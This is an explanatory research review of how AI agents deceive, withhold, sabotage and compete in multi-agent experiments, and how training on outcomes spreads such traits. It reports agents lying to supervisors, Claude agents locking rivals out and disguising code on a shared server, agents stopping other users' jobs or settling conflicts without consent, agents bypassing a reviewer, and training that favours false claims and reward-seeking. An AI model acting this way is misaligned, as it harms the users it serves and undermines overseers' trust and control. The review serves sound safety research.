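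*LH-Deception* tested 11 models as workers on long tasks, with another agent supervising and giving feedback over many steps. A separate auditor then read the whole record. Deception varied by model, became more common as events put more pressure on the worker, and steadily lowered the supervisor's trust. The auditor also found chains in which one deception led to another, which a single-question test can't detect.

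### When agents can stay silent

Every agent in *When Agents Lie* had to make an announcement, so an agent that planned to mislead the others had to plan a false one. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed that requirement to test whether the high rate of planned lying came from the models or from the rules. Shi's thesis describes the design in full.

Four agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, keep a settlement alive for ten rounds. It starts with 10 units of food and 8 of water and uses one of each per round, so it dies unless somebody delivers more. The agents start in different regions and can see only their current region. In each round, an agent writes a private plan and may send one public and one private message. It then moves, gathers resources, delivers them or waits. The prompts don't mention honesty or deception, and there is no payoff table.

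Only the agents' goals varied. In "aligned" groups, all four agents had the goal of ensuring the settlement's survival. ("Aligned" here means sharing the group's goal, not being safe in the broader sense.) In competitive groups, each agent's goal was to end with the most resources. Mixed groups had two agents with the survival goal, one with the competitive goal and one whose only goal was to visit every region. Each kind of group played 50 games.

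| | Aligned | Mixed | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per agent per round | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Checkable messages classed as deceptive | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
| Agent turns with unplanned deception | 20.10% | 12.20% | 6.15% |
| Agent turns with planned deception | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
| Planned cases with no deceptive message | 61.1% | 85.2% | 92.9% |

Agents with a shared goal had the highest proportion of deceptive messages. They also sent about twice as many messages per turn as the competing agents, so the gap is wider per turn than per message. The competing agents planned far more deception but usually carried it out by staying silent.

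Multiplying the last two rows shows that agents planned a deception and then sent a deceptive message in 1.8% of turns in the aligned and competitive groups, and in 1.5% of turns in the mixed groups. So the goal strongly affected how often agents planned to withhold information, but had almost no effect on how often they planned and sent a false or misleading message.

The high rates of premeditation in the earlier games therefore can't be treated as a fixed property of the models. Models that may stay silent mostly plan what to leave out, instead of planning false statements as they do when they must speak. The experiments also differ in their models, tasks and payoffs, so the freedom to stay silent may not explain the whole difference.

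### Is that definition of deception too broad?

The 28.65% figure depends on an unusual definition of deception. The researchers compared each message with a log of what the sender had personally seen. If an agent made a claim about a region it had never visited, they counted the claim as a fabrication, even if it was true and another agent had reported it. For example, if one agent finds food in the forest and tells a second, who has never been there, the second agent's report to a third counts as a fabrication. Vague wording could also count as deception, such as mentioning "some" food after seeing five or more units.

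Neither message has to contradict anything the sender believes, so neither is necessarily deception as defined at the start of this section. Shi acknowledges counting true second-hand reports as fabrications, and says this is deliberate because comparing claims with the real state of the world would excuse an agent whose invention happened to be correct. That is a fair point, but a better test would compare each claim with everything the agent had seen or heard, which would catch inventions without penalising agents for passing on news.

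The problem affects the main comparison because agents trying to save a settlement have more reason to share news than agents competing for resources. It could also explain why most of the deception in the aligned groups was unplanned. An agent that honestly repeats a report has no deceptive plan, so the study's method would label its message an "impulsive" deception.

Repeated news can't explain all of the fabrication, because rates were already between 5% and 15% in the first round, when the agents had no earlier reports to pass on. By the last round they had risen to between 31% and 41%. Shi links the increase to growing scarcity but notes that other conditions changed during the game too. The amount of second-hand news would also have grown.

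The difference between private and public messages is another sign of real deception. Among competitors, 43.7% of private messages were deceptive, compared with 16.3% of public ones. There were only 87 private messages in that condition, but agents honestly repeating what they had heard would produce this gap only if they passed on much more news in private.

Whether silence counts as deception depends on what the other agents expect. An agent that finds gold and tells nobody hasn't sent a false message, and in a competition it may have no duty to share. Its silence misleads the others when they expect a report and take its absence to mean that there is nothing to report. Silence can also do harm without misleading anyone. The competitors delivered resources to the settlement about half as often as the aligned agents did, and their settlement died in 3 of 50 games, while the aligned agents'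 settlement always survived. "Withholding" describes most of this behaviour better than "deception".

To catch both patterns, a monitor has to read agents' plans for intended silence and their messages for made-up claims that first appear there. Identifying deception in plans is also difficult. In the researchers' first keyword search, about 94% of the flagged cases were false alarms. They reduced this to below 5% by having a language model judge whether the kind of deception in the plan matched what the agent then did.

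### Can agents tell who is lying?

A lie does less damage if the listener learns to discount the liar. Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that has to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it can't see. It relies on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlap. One scout gives false reports at a fixed rate. Nobody tells the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but it can work this out because the liar's reports eventually contradict those of honest scouts.

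Anthropic compared its Claude models with two simple policies for handling scouts' reports. One trusts every report and averages them, and the other ignores a scout as soon as two others have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second policy. In the route task, Claude Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly as the dishonest scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

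Lies in real negotiations are likely to be harder to spot than in this test. The scripted liar doesn't adapt, build up trust before an important lie or work with accomplices, and other scouts can always contradict it. A buyer who hears about a rival offer usually has nobody to ask. Still, the test shows that some current models can become suspicious without a warning, at least when there are contradictions to find.

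An agent also has to act sensibly on what it learns. When the lone Llama agent dined with four Claude agents, its trust in them rose from 2.08 to 3.27 out of 5, even though they kept ordering the expensive dish at its expense. Shi treats this as evidence that an agent's reported trust is an unreliable guide to how well it is doing, though the top score means that a player reliably does what it announces, and the Claude agents mostly did. Llama correctly judged them more honest but still ordered the cheap dish about half the time.

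Developers also cannot solve the problem just by making agents more suspicious. In another of Anthropic's tests, a group could reach the right answer only if it believed a member whose information nobody else could confirm. An agent that dismissed every uncorroborated report would avoid believing some lies, but it would also ignore that member.

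## Conflict, sabotage and failures to share

Agents that share a server, budget or calendar can harm one another without sending false messages. In August 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which agents with incompatible instructions began to sabotage one another. The experiment was modelled on behaviour Anthropic had seen in real deployments.

### Three agents and one server

Each run used three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. The researchers told all three agents to rewrite a Python program on a fourth, shared machine, but told one to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. At first, none of the agents knew that the others existed. The researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

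All the models soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They locked one another out of the shared machine, wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' software, and disguised their own code as another agent's. The researchers created the conflict by choosing tasks that couldn't all succeed, but Anthropic mentions no instruction to defend the work or treat anyone as an opponent, so the sabotage was emergent.

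### From a blocked task to a presumed enemy

An agent that finds its work undone cannot tell from the result alone whether the cause was a saboteur or a colleague with a different assignment. Suppose one of three agents assumes sabotage, restores its version and adds a program that removes any competing version. The other two then see their own work disappear, and they have better grounds for suspicion than the first agent had. Each agent can regard its own actions as defence while giving the others more evidence of an attack.

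Anthropic attributes the worst escalation, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment had no version in which the agents knew about the conflicting instructions from the start. Such a version would show how much of the hostility came from missing information.

Knowing about a conflict doesn't always stop an agent from interfering. In *ClashBench* (2026), a test in which an agent needs a resource that another party is already using, agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs under the default conditions and in 77.7% of runs with deliberate interference. Agents often told their user about the problem but went on resolving it without waiting for permission. The harness also affected behaviour. In one conflict, Claude Code refused to stop the other party's program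 without authorisation, while OpenCode, another harness, sent the command to stop it.

Some of Anthropic's agents also acknowledged that their actions could do harm. One Claude Mythos Preview agent wrote that locking the others out was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against the prospect of an endless fight that would make the server unusable.

### Force, passivity or truce

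Anthropic classified a run as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

That 98% describes only how the runs ended. Along the way, the Mythos models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict more constructively, and in some runs an agent that had already won by force reversed its actions. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action more quickly.

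Agents could reach a truce once they realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. In many of these runs, the agents apologised in shared files or the notes attached to code changes, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead settled the matter by comparing how well the program ran in each language. A Rust agent had proposed objective, measurable criteria partly because it expected Rust to win on them. It looked for measures the others would accept as neutral, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and conceded.

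The contest was better than sabotage, but two of the three agents abandoned their users' instructions under a deal that no user had approved. A party with a stake in the result had also helped choose the criteria. A truce that hands the decision back to a person avoids this problem. Anthropic's figure counts both kinds of truce, so it is a better measure of whether agents stop fighting than of whether they stay loyal to their users.

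### Why identical agents can do worse together

Anthropic's agents lowered their own rewards by all defecting at once in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs from the start of this report, an agent that stops cooperating gets 3 points instead of 2 if the other agent keeps cooperating. But the other agent is a copy with the same model and much the same history, so it is likely to defect in the same round, and then each gets 1.

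Similarity also makes agents crowd the same resource. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second, and one run produced 2.4 million job requests but only 117 accepted jobs. Sending requests more often makes sense for a single agent, but if all the agents do it, none gets a larger share and the system clogs up. Very different agents would have the same incentive, so similarity is only part of the explanation.

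*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tests similarity more directly. Groups of nine agents received the same record and chose between options. The agents in a group each saw a different number in one condition, the same number in another, and no number in a third. Across all groups, the first two conditions used the same prompts and differed only in how those prompts were distributed among groups. With the model Sol, groups averaged 7.25 completed tasks when the numbers differed, 5.12 when they matched and 6.00 with no number. Gemini's averages were 7.25, 5.50 and 5.04.

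The numbers helped because they gave agents in the same group a basis for choosing differently, but they don't always work. Haiku agents chose the same option in every condition, and Luna agents changed only four of 216 decisions.

### "Tribes" around a scarce resource

Mori and Johnson studied a smaller version of the crowding problem, with three or four agents that couldn't communicate. In each round, every agent either requested one unit of a resource or stayed away. With four agents and two units, demand exceeded supply in 72.5% of rounds for larger models and 53.8% for smaller ones. If each agent had decided by tossing a coin, demand would have exceeded supply in only 31.25% of rounds on average.

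The coin toss is a good benchmark for the safety of the system, but the agents' payoffs reward requesting more often than that. An agent gained a point for requesting when there was room, or for staying away when there was an overload, and otherwise lost a point. Against three coin-tossers, a request wins half the time, while staying away wins only one time in eight. If all four agents choose independently, neither option is better once each requests about 65% of the time, and overloads then occur in 57% of rounds. The smaller models did about as well as this selfish benchmark, and the larger ones did clearly worse. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that other factors varied between those runs, so model size may not be the cause.

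The "tribes" in the paper's title are three statistical clusters of agents, which the researchers call aggressive, conservative and opportunistic. The agents didn't know who else was playing and had no group to be loyal to. Many had assigned personalities, which strongly affected the results. In groups of three competing for one unit, overloads occurred in 89% of rounds when every agent had an optimistic personality and in 25% when every agent was cautious. The experiments provide better evidence that a prompt can make a whole group ask for too much than evidence that agents form tribes.

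### Groups of hundreds

Calling a model before every move is too expensive for very large groups, so Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had each of three models describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program. Every prompt asked for either a "collective" attitude, using words such as "altruistic", or a "selfish" one. Because the prompts determined which programs were meant to be selfish, the study mainly examined what happens when the two kinds of program mix.

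The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. The table shows the population after 2,000 generations in three games. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
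| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting a shared stock | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Arithmetic explains much of the collapse. In this public goods game, the pot doubles and is then divided equally among n players, so a contributor gets back 2/n of each unit. That is half a unit in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Cooperators in small groups are also more likely to be grouped only with each other. If half the users are collective, 1 in 16 random groups of four contains only collective users, and its success gives others a reason to copy it. A random group of 64 almost never consists only of cooperators.

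Willis and colleagues don't present this as a forecast. They assume that users care only about payoffs and can switch freely, and that the programs can't communicate or recognise one another. Under these assumptions, the study shows how competition between users can spread selfish instructions even if no model becomes more selfish.

### Six games with high stakes

*GT-HarmBench* covers a wider range of conflicts. It uses GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a database of AI risks into scenarios that fit six two-player games. The current version has 1,535 scenarios, down from 2,009 in an early version. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons.

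Fifteen models played against copies of themselves. The table gives the share of cases with the highest total payoff for the two sides.

| Game | What makes it difficult | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each side gains by defecting | 47% | 2% to 98% |
| Chicken | Disaster follows if neither side yields | 77% | 36% to 92% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to match but prefer different options | 47% | 23% to 68% |
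| Stag Hunt | The best joint choice is risky alone | 57% | 20% to 85% |
| Coordination | Both only need to match | 80% | 50% to 92% |
| No Conflict | Nothing | 100% | 96% to 100% |

The weighted average was 61%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate in the prisoner's dilemma and Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest. General capability didn't predict the ranking. Pairs of different models scored 6 points lower on average than pairs of copies, and most of that loss fell on the more cooperative models.

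The researchers also changed the rules for six of the models by adding text to the stories. A trusted mediator that recommended an action to each side raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, while contracts raised it by 3. But the mediator existed only in the prompt, and a model that follows most suggestions would improve in the same way. The result therefore doesn't establish that agents would trust and obey a real mediator when they could gain more by defecting.

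In Chicken, two of the changes increased mutual crashes, from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. This happened because models often drove straight after learning that the other player would swerve. Driving straight is the best reply to a player who will swerve, but if both players receive the same assurance and reason this way, they crash.

### One agent each, or one for everybody

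The agents in these games have opposed interests by design. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied everyday work where users' requests compete but leave room for compromise. It used 77 scenarios to compare a single agent serving all the users with a team in which each user had their own agent. The table gives results for two Claude models as percentages of the best achievable outcome, with team members able to message one another.

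| Task | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging code before a deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Booking urgent patients | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In a fourth task, group orders and bookings, a single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team did.

When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, much of the damage came from agents doing nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Having a team leader with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size, which fits the explanation that no agent had taken responsibility for setting priorities.

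Other agents were too forceful. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such takeovers usually achieved a higher total value than runs of the same scenario without them, perhaps because an agent had begun to set priorities. But a score for the whole group hides the harm to the users whose jobs were stopped.

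Some failures came from how messages were delivered. In the group orders, the request had reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of completed team runs, but the agent had read it in only 47% to 67%. The researchers reran failed orders with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this software, 73% of the failed Opus 5 orders succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it.

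In this comparison, a single agent has two advantages: it sees every request and it serves every user. The clinic results help separate the two. When Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient in time after the patient's details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts in 80% of cases. Telling the agents to insist on a same-day visit, use information from other callers and book before ending the call raised the team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. In that setting, at least, separate agents could do the job once they had a clear procedure.

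### Why other experiments find so much cooperation

These results seem to conflict with experiments in which models are very cooperative. In one repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, agents cooperated in about 90% of rounds, and in another, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated even in most final rounds.

Much of the difference comes from the games. Unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, the three agents on Anthropic's server had no cooperative move that would benefit them all, because any working result meant two of them failed their tasks. Sharing a scarce resource requires agents to act differently from one another, so willingness to cooperate isn't enough. In Willis and colleagues' disaster game, half the group had to contribute and any further contribution was wasted. Groups with only collective strategies did worse than evenly mixed ones because too many members contributed.

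How the game is described also matters. A *GT-HarmBench* story describes the other side, what it wants and what cooperation would achieve. On the shared server, agents had to discover all of this while their work kept disappearing. Claude models were the most cooperative family in the stories, yet every Claude model that Anthropic put on the server began with sabotage. A model that reliably cooperates when the choice is laid out may still fail to notice that cooperation is an option when nobody points it out.

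Whether agents cooperate also depends on their goals and on the model used. Agents usually defected when the prisoner's dilemma stories were reduced to bare payoffs, and an agent with its own user to serve has a reason to put that user first. Even with the same stories, one model cooperated 98% of the time and another 2%, so an average across language models depends heavily on which ones the researchers tested. Agents can also cooperate at other people's expense, as cartels do. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) examines agents with separate rewards that do one another favours in a shared workspace, bypassing the reviewer who is supposed to approve changes.

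Communication helps most when agents need to divide something up and have time to read what others send. Opus 5 teams sharing the computing budget reached 30% of the best outcome when they could message one another, but 7% when they could not. In the clinic, where agents could already see shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messaging, reaching 81% rather than 70%.

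## How strategies change when agents are trained on outcomes

An agent can change its strategy during a game without any change to its model. For example, when Claude agents mostly stopped lying after one round of the Diner's Dilemma, only the text they read had changed.

Training on outcomes changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any text. In reinforcement learning (RL), developers let a model act, score the results, and adjust the weights so that actions with good scores become more likely. The change remains after the game ends, and every copy of the trained model has it. If a model learns in this way that a certain kind of lie scores well, erasing its notes won't undo that learning. Automatic prompt rewriting, which made high prices more stable in an experiment described earlier, selects strategies by their results, like RL, but anyone can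 undo it by restoring the old prompt.

### Navigators and billboards

In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) trained two populations of agents against each other on a simplified map of New York City. The 150 "Blue" agents each try to reach a destination while avoiding billboards. The 100 "Red" agents try to persuade them to pass the billboards, which brings in advertising revenue. Agents can't see which side the others are on, so a Blue agent that receives directions has to decide whether to trust them.

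All 250 agents started out on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The researchers ran the simulation once with the untrained model and then repeated three steps ten times:

1. They labelled records from the latest simulation as desirable or undesirable, and used a larger model, Qwen3-14B, to expand them to 3,600 desirable and 1,500 undesirable examples.
2. They trained the agents on these examples, with separate settings for Blue and Red.
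3. They ran the simulation again with the trained agents, which produced the records for the next round.

### The training objective, term by term

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only a verdict of good or bad on each example. Some other methods need pairs of answers to the same situation, or a score for each step, and whole journeys through a city rarely provide either. KTO starts from the quantity

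r = β × log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here x is the situation, y is the agent's response, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a fixed reference model gives it. So r is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely. The constant β controls how strongly the objective keeps the model close to the reference model.

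Training then adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of two averages:

- over desirable examples, w₊ × log(1 + e^−(r − z₀));
- over undesirable examples, w₋ × log(1 + e^−(z₀ − r)).

The first average shrinks as r rises above the baseline z₀, and the second shrinks as r falls below it. The constants w₊ and w₋ set how much each kind of example counts. KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In KTO, z₀ acts as that reference point.

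If β, w₊ and w₋ are 1 and z₀ is 0, every example contributes log 2, or 0.69, before training, when r is 0. If training then doubles a response's probability, its contribution drops to 0.41 if the response is desirable and rises to 1.10 if it is undesirable.

No term in this formula measures honesty. If a Red agent's label depends on whether it diverted someone, training reinforces a successful lie as much as a successful truthful remark. The labels also apply to whole journeys, so training reinforces a foolish move on a successful journey along with the sensible ones.

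### Resisting the advice and passing the billboard anyway

Task success, the share of Blue agents that reached their destination, rose from 46.0% with the untrained model to 57.3% in round ten. Susceptibility, the share that visited a billboard at any point, was lowest in round eight, at 70.7%. Yet in every round, Blue agents rejected more than 90% of individual suggestions to go to a billboard.

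These numbers are consistent because an agent can visit a billboard and still reach its destination. In round ten at least 28% of Blue agents must have done both, because the two shares, 57.3% and at least 70.7%, add up to at least 128%.

Resistance is also measured per suggestion, and susceptibility per journey. If each suggestion independently works 10% of the time, an agent that hears 12 on one journey will follow at least one with probability 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%.

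The definition of resistance is also narrow. A Blue agent counts as resisting a suggestion if its next move isn't to the suggested billboard. This includes an agent that turns towards the billboard and gets there three moves later, as well as one that ignores the advice and later passes a billboard by accident. Running the simulation without Red agents would show how common such accidents are.

Sinha and colleagues examined 1,500 journeys and concluded that Red agents succeed mainly through persistence. After a single contact with a Red agent, 56.6% of Blue agents visited a billboard, compared with 94.8% after several contacts. Of those that rejected the first bad suggestion, 84.6% eventually visited one. The conclusion is plausible, but a longer journey brings both more conversations and more chances to pass a billboard by accident. The researchers call their analysis descriptive. Its "delayed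 compromise" category has a susceptibility of 100% because it includes only agents that resisted at first and gave in later.

It is less certain that training made the Blue agents better. If each rate comes from one simulation of 150 Blue agents, success rose from 69 agents to 86. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between two simulations about one time in 20, and the success rate fluctuated over the ten rounds, with round ten the highest. The Red agents were changing too, so the Blue agents may have done better because their opponents got worse. Matching the final Blue agents with the original Red agents would settle that. The Blue agents may also have gained some skill from the larger model that expanded the examples, and Sinha and colleagues accept that the gains can't be attributed to KTO alone.

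The same noise weakens the claim of a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. That claim is based largely on the fact that the safest round wasn't the most successful one, which could easily happen by chance.

### A "neutral" study with an assigned manipulator

Sinha and colleagues describe their approach as a "neutral empirical stance", meaning that they measure behaviour and draw no conclusions about what agents think or whether they are conscious. This neutrality applies only to interpretation, because the instructions give Red agents the objective of manipulating Blue agents. Their deception is part of the assigned role, as it is for a werewolf in Werewolf, so the phrase "emergent deception" in the paper's subtitle is a misnomer.

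Selective trust and adaptation could still emerge, because the Blue agents' objective mentions responding selectively to advice, but nobody told them which advice to believe. In later rounds they followed helpful suggestions from other Blue agents more often, while still rejecting most suggestions to visit a billboard. The increase in trust and the decrease in "over-refusal", which the paper presents as two improvements, are the same improvement, because by its definitions the two rates always add up to 100%.

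Even this might not involve judging who is trustworthy. An agent that had learned where the billboards are could reject bad directions without judging the speaker. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may have memorised features of the map. Running the agents on a new map with the billboards in different places would test this.

Three language models from different companies also read a sample of journeys and scored them from 1 to 5. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.648 on how purposefully an agent pursued its destination and 0.204 on how well it withstood manipulation. On manipulation, the judges disagreed about 80% as much as they would have by scoring at random, so their scores are very weak evidence about it. The billboard counts don't depend on these scores.

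### Training to win customers, votes and attention

Training can also lead models to make false statements more often, even when they are instructed to be truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) told two small open-weight models to be truthful, then trained them only on whether an audience preferred their messages.

The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, read both and each chose one. In the simpler of two training methods, rejection fine-tuning, the researchers discarded the less popular version and trained the model to produce text like the one most of the audience preferred.

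They then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task. Each trained model competed with its untrained version, and GPT-4o checked the messages against the source material. These are the results for rejection fine-tuning:

| Task and model | Contests won after training | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
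| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. In another example, a trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Both models also used more populist rhetoric and encouraged harmful behaviour more often. The second training method, which also taught the models to predict the audience's comments, had similar effects. After this training, the share of Qwen's social media posts that were false reached 4.79%.

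The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The first figure also means that Llama's win rate was 6.3 percentage points above 50%, not that sales rose by 6.3%. Under the training method that produced that win rate, Llama's misleading pitches rose by only 5.7% in relative terms.

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's misleading sales pitches, for example, rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15. Only the rise in Qwen's false social media posts, from 17 to 41, is clearly too large to be chance. The other increases are more convincing together than separately, since rates rose under both methods for nine of the ten combinations of model and harm. But success and misstatement didn't always rise together. Qwen's misleading pitches increased by more than half while it gained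 almost no customers, and Llama's false social media posts became less common while it gained readers.

The gain in persuasiveness seems real, because people chose the trained Llama model's sales text over the original in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its win rate with the simulated audience. But the simulated audience could not check claims or return products, so the seller faced no penalty for inventing details. In a real market, refunds, reviews and consumer law would make some false claims unprofitable.

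### Selection among competing strategies

A little arithmetic shows how choosing winners can spread a false claim that nobody asked for. Suppose a share p of a model's pitches contain one. When a pitch with a false claim meets a pitch without one, let it win with probability w. Of all random pairs, p² consist of two false pitches, and 2p(1 − p) are mixed. The share of winners with a false claim is therefore

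p² + 2p(1 − p)w = p + p(1 − p)(2w − 1).

Selecting the winner from each pair of outputs makes a trait more common whenever outputs with the trait win more than half of their contests against outputs without it. For example, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that are misleading would rise from 0.91% to 1.43% if misleading pitches won 79% of these contests and the trained model copied the winners exactly. One round of this selection can at most double the share of a rare trait, but the share of Qwen's social media posts that were false more than doubled. The increase beyond doubling is small enough to be chance, but training might also have spread a more specific, confident style that produces new errors.

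The formula is a special case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which the change in a trait's average value depends on how the trait varies with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies that equation to RL. In its simplest experiment, the reward depended only on the quality of an answer, not on a separate trait. The trait still spread when it tended to occur in good answers and declined when it tended to occur in bad ones. It couldn't change if no answer showed it.

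False claims may therefore spread even if they never persuade a customer, as long as they are more common in pitches that win for some other reason, such as being livelier. Researchers could test this by removing every false pitch from the winners before training and checking whether persuasiveness still improves. If it does, sellers can get most of the benefit without making false claims.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same idea for prediction. It found that a behaviour's frequency before RL was informative but could change dramatically, and that forecasts improved when they also included the behaviour's advantage under the reward. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts, with an average advantage Ā over the other attempts, each batch of training adds

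κη × π × Ā

to its log-weight, which governs how often the model chooses it. Here κη is a constant for the training recipe. A common behaviour with a small advantage can thus grow as fast as a rare one with a large advantage.

How common a strategy is before training can affect the outcome, as it can for single traits. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies models whose problem-solving becomes less varied during RL. It derives an equation in which the change in a solution path's probability is roughly that probability times its fitness, plus random noise. Biologists call this replicator dynamics. If two strategies earn equally well, the more common one gains more in absolute terms from the same reward, and noise can determine which one dominates, so two companies could train the same model in the same market and end up with different strategies.

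Selection can also happen between deployed agents, as owners keep those that do well and drop the rest. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a family of identical agents in a situation where people sometimes reward completing the task and sometimes reward the alternative. All the agents face the same situation at once, so if they all take the unrewarded action, none survive. In the simplest case, every rewarded agent leaves the same number of copies. If people then reward completing the task 80% of the time, the family grows fastest in the long run when 80% of its members complete it. Competition can therefore favour a family whose members behave inconsistently.

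### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a general framework for these effects, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, so that developers can act on the cause of a misaligned trait instead of only its symptoms. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models.

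It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Suppose training covers 100 games equally. A trick that works in one game earns reward in 1% of training, while a habit of working out what the scorer rewards can earn reward in all of it. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough. If this holds for real models, adding more games to an agent's training could make it rely less on any particular trick and more on working out what the scorer rewards.

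An agent doesn't need to seek reward to behave badly. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking, where a model reasons about what will score well, from reward hacking, where it gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. A model can do either without the other. The false pitches in El and Zou's experiment could have spread without the model reasoning about how to win customers.

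### Creating a disposition or revealing one

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Echo Chamber* that RL amplifies behaviours learned in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. If so, one could say that RL reveals what the model was already disposed to do. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) finds that this depends on the training run. With too few successes to learn from, RL strengthened what the model already did. Above a threshold number of successes, the model found a new action and also used it under other rules. The experiments covered one kind of decision, and the researchers couldn't yet run the same training on a real pre-trained language model.

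"Revealing" is also a poor word for a large amplification. A model that lies in one negotiation in a thousand before training and in every second one afterwards has acquired a disposition in every sense that matters to the people it deals with. A disposition in this sense is a tendency that persists across situations, and four kinds of evidence would show that training in games had created one:

1. The behaviour is much more common after training than before, on the same prompts, with no record of earlier games. To claim that it is wholly new, researchers need many samples from the untrained model. Even 3,000 samples without a single case only show that the rate is probably below 0.1%.
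2. It appears outside the game. A Red agent that had learned to divert travellers might, for example, mislead a colleague in an office task with no advertising and no instruction to manipulate.
3. A control model doesn't show it. The control should get the same amount of training on the same material, but with winners chosen at random or false messages removed.
4. It persists when honesty pays at least as well, and survives a plain instruction to be truthful.

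The second kind is the most important, because an agent can learn a rule for one game without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, build an economic model around this difference. Their agent follows its training in situations the training covered and otherwise acts on its own preferences, which training may have shifted. Good behaviour in the trained situations is therefore weak evidence about those preferences. Studies of other kinds of training have tested models much more widely than the game studies have. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put agents through more than 100 training sequences and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained models on traits such as truthfulness and fairness to see whether the benefits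 spread beyond the training tasks.

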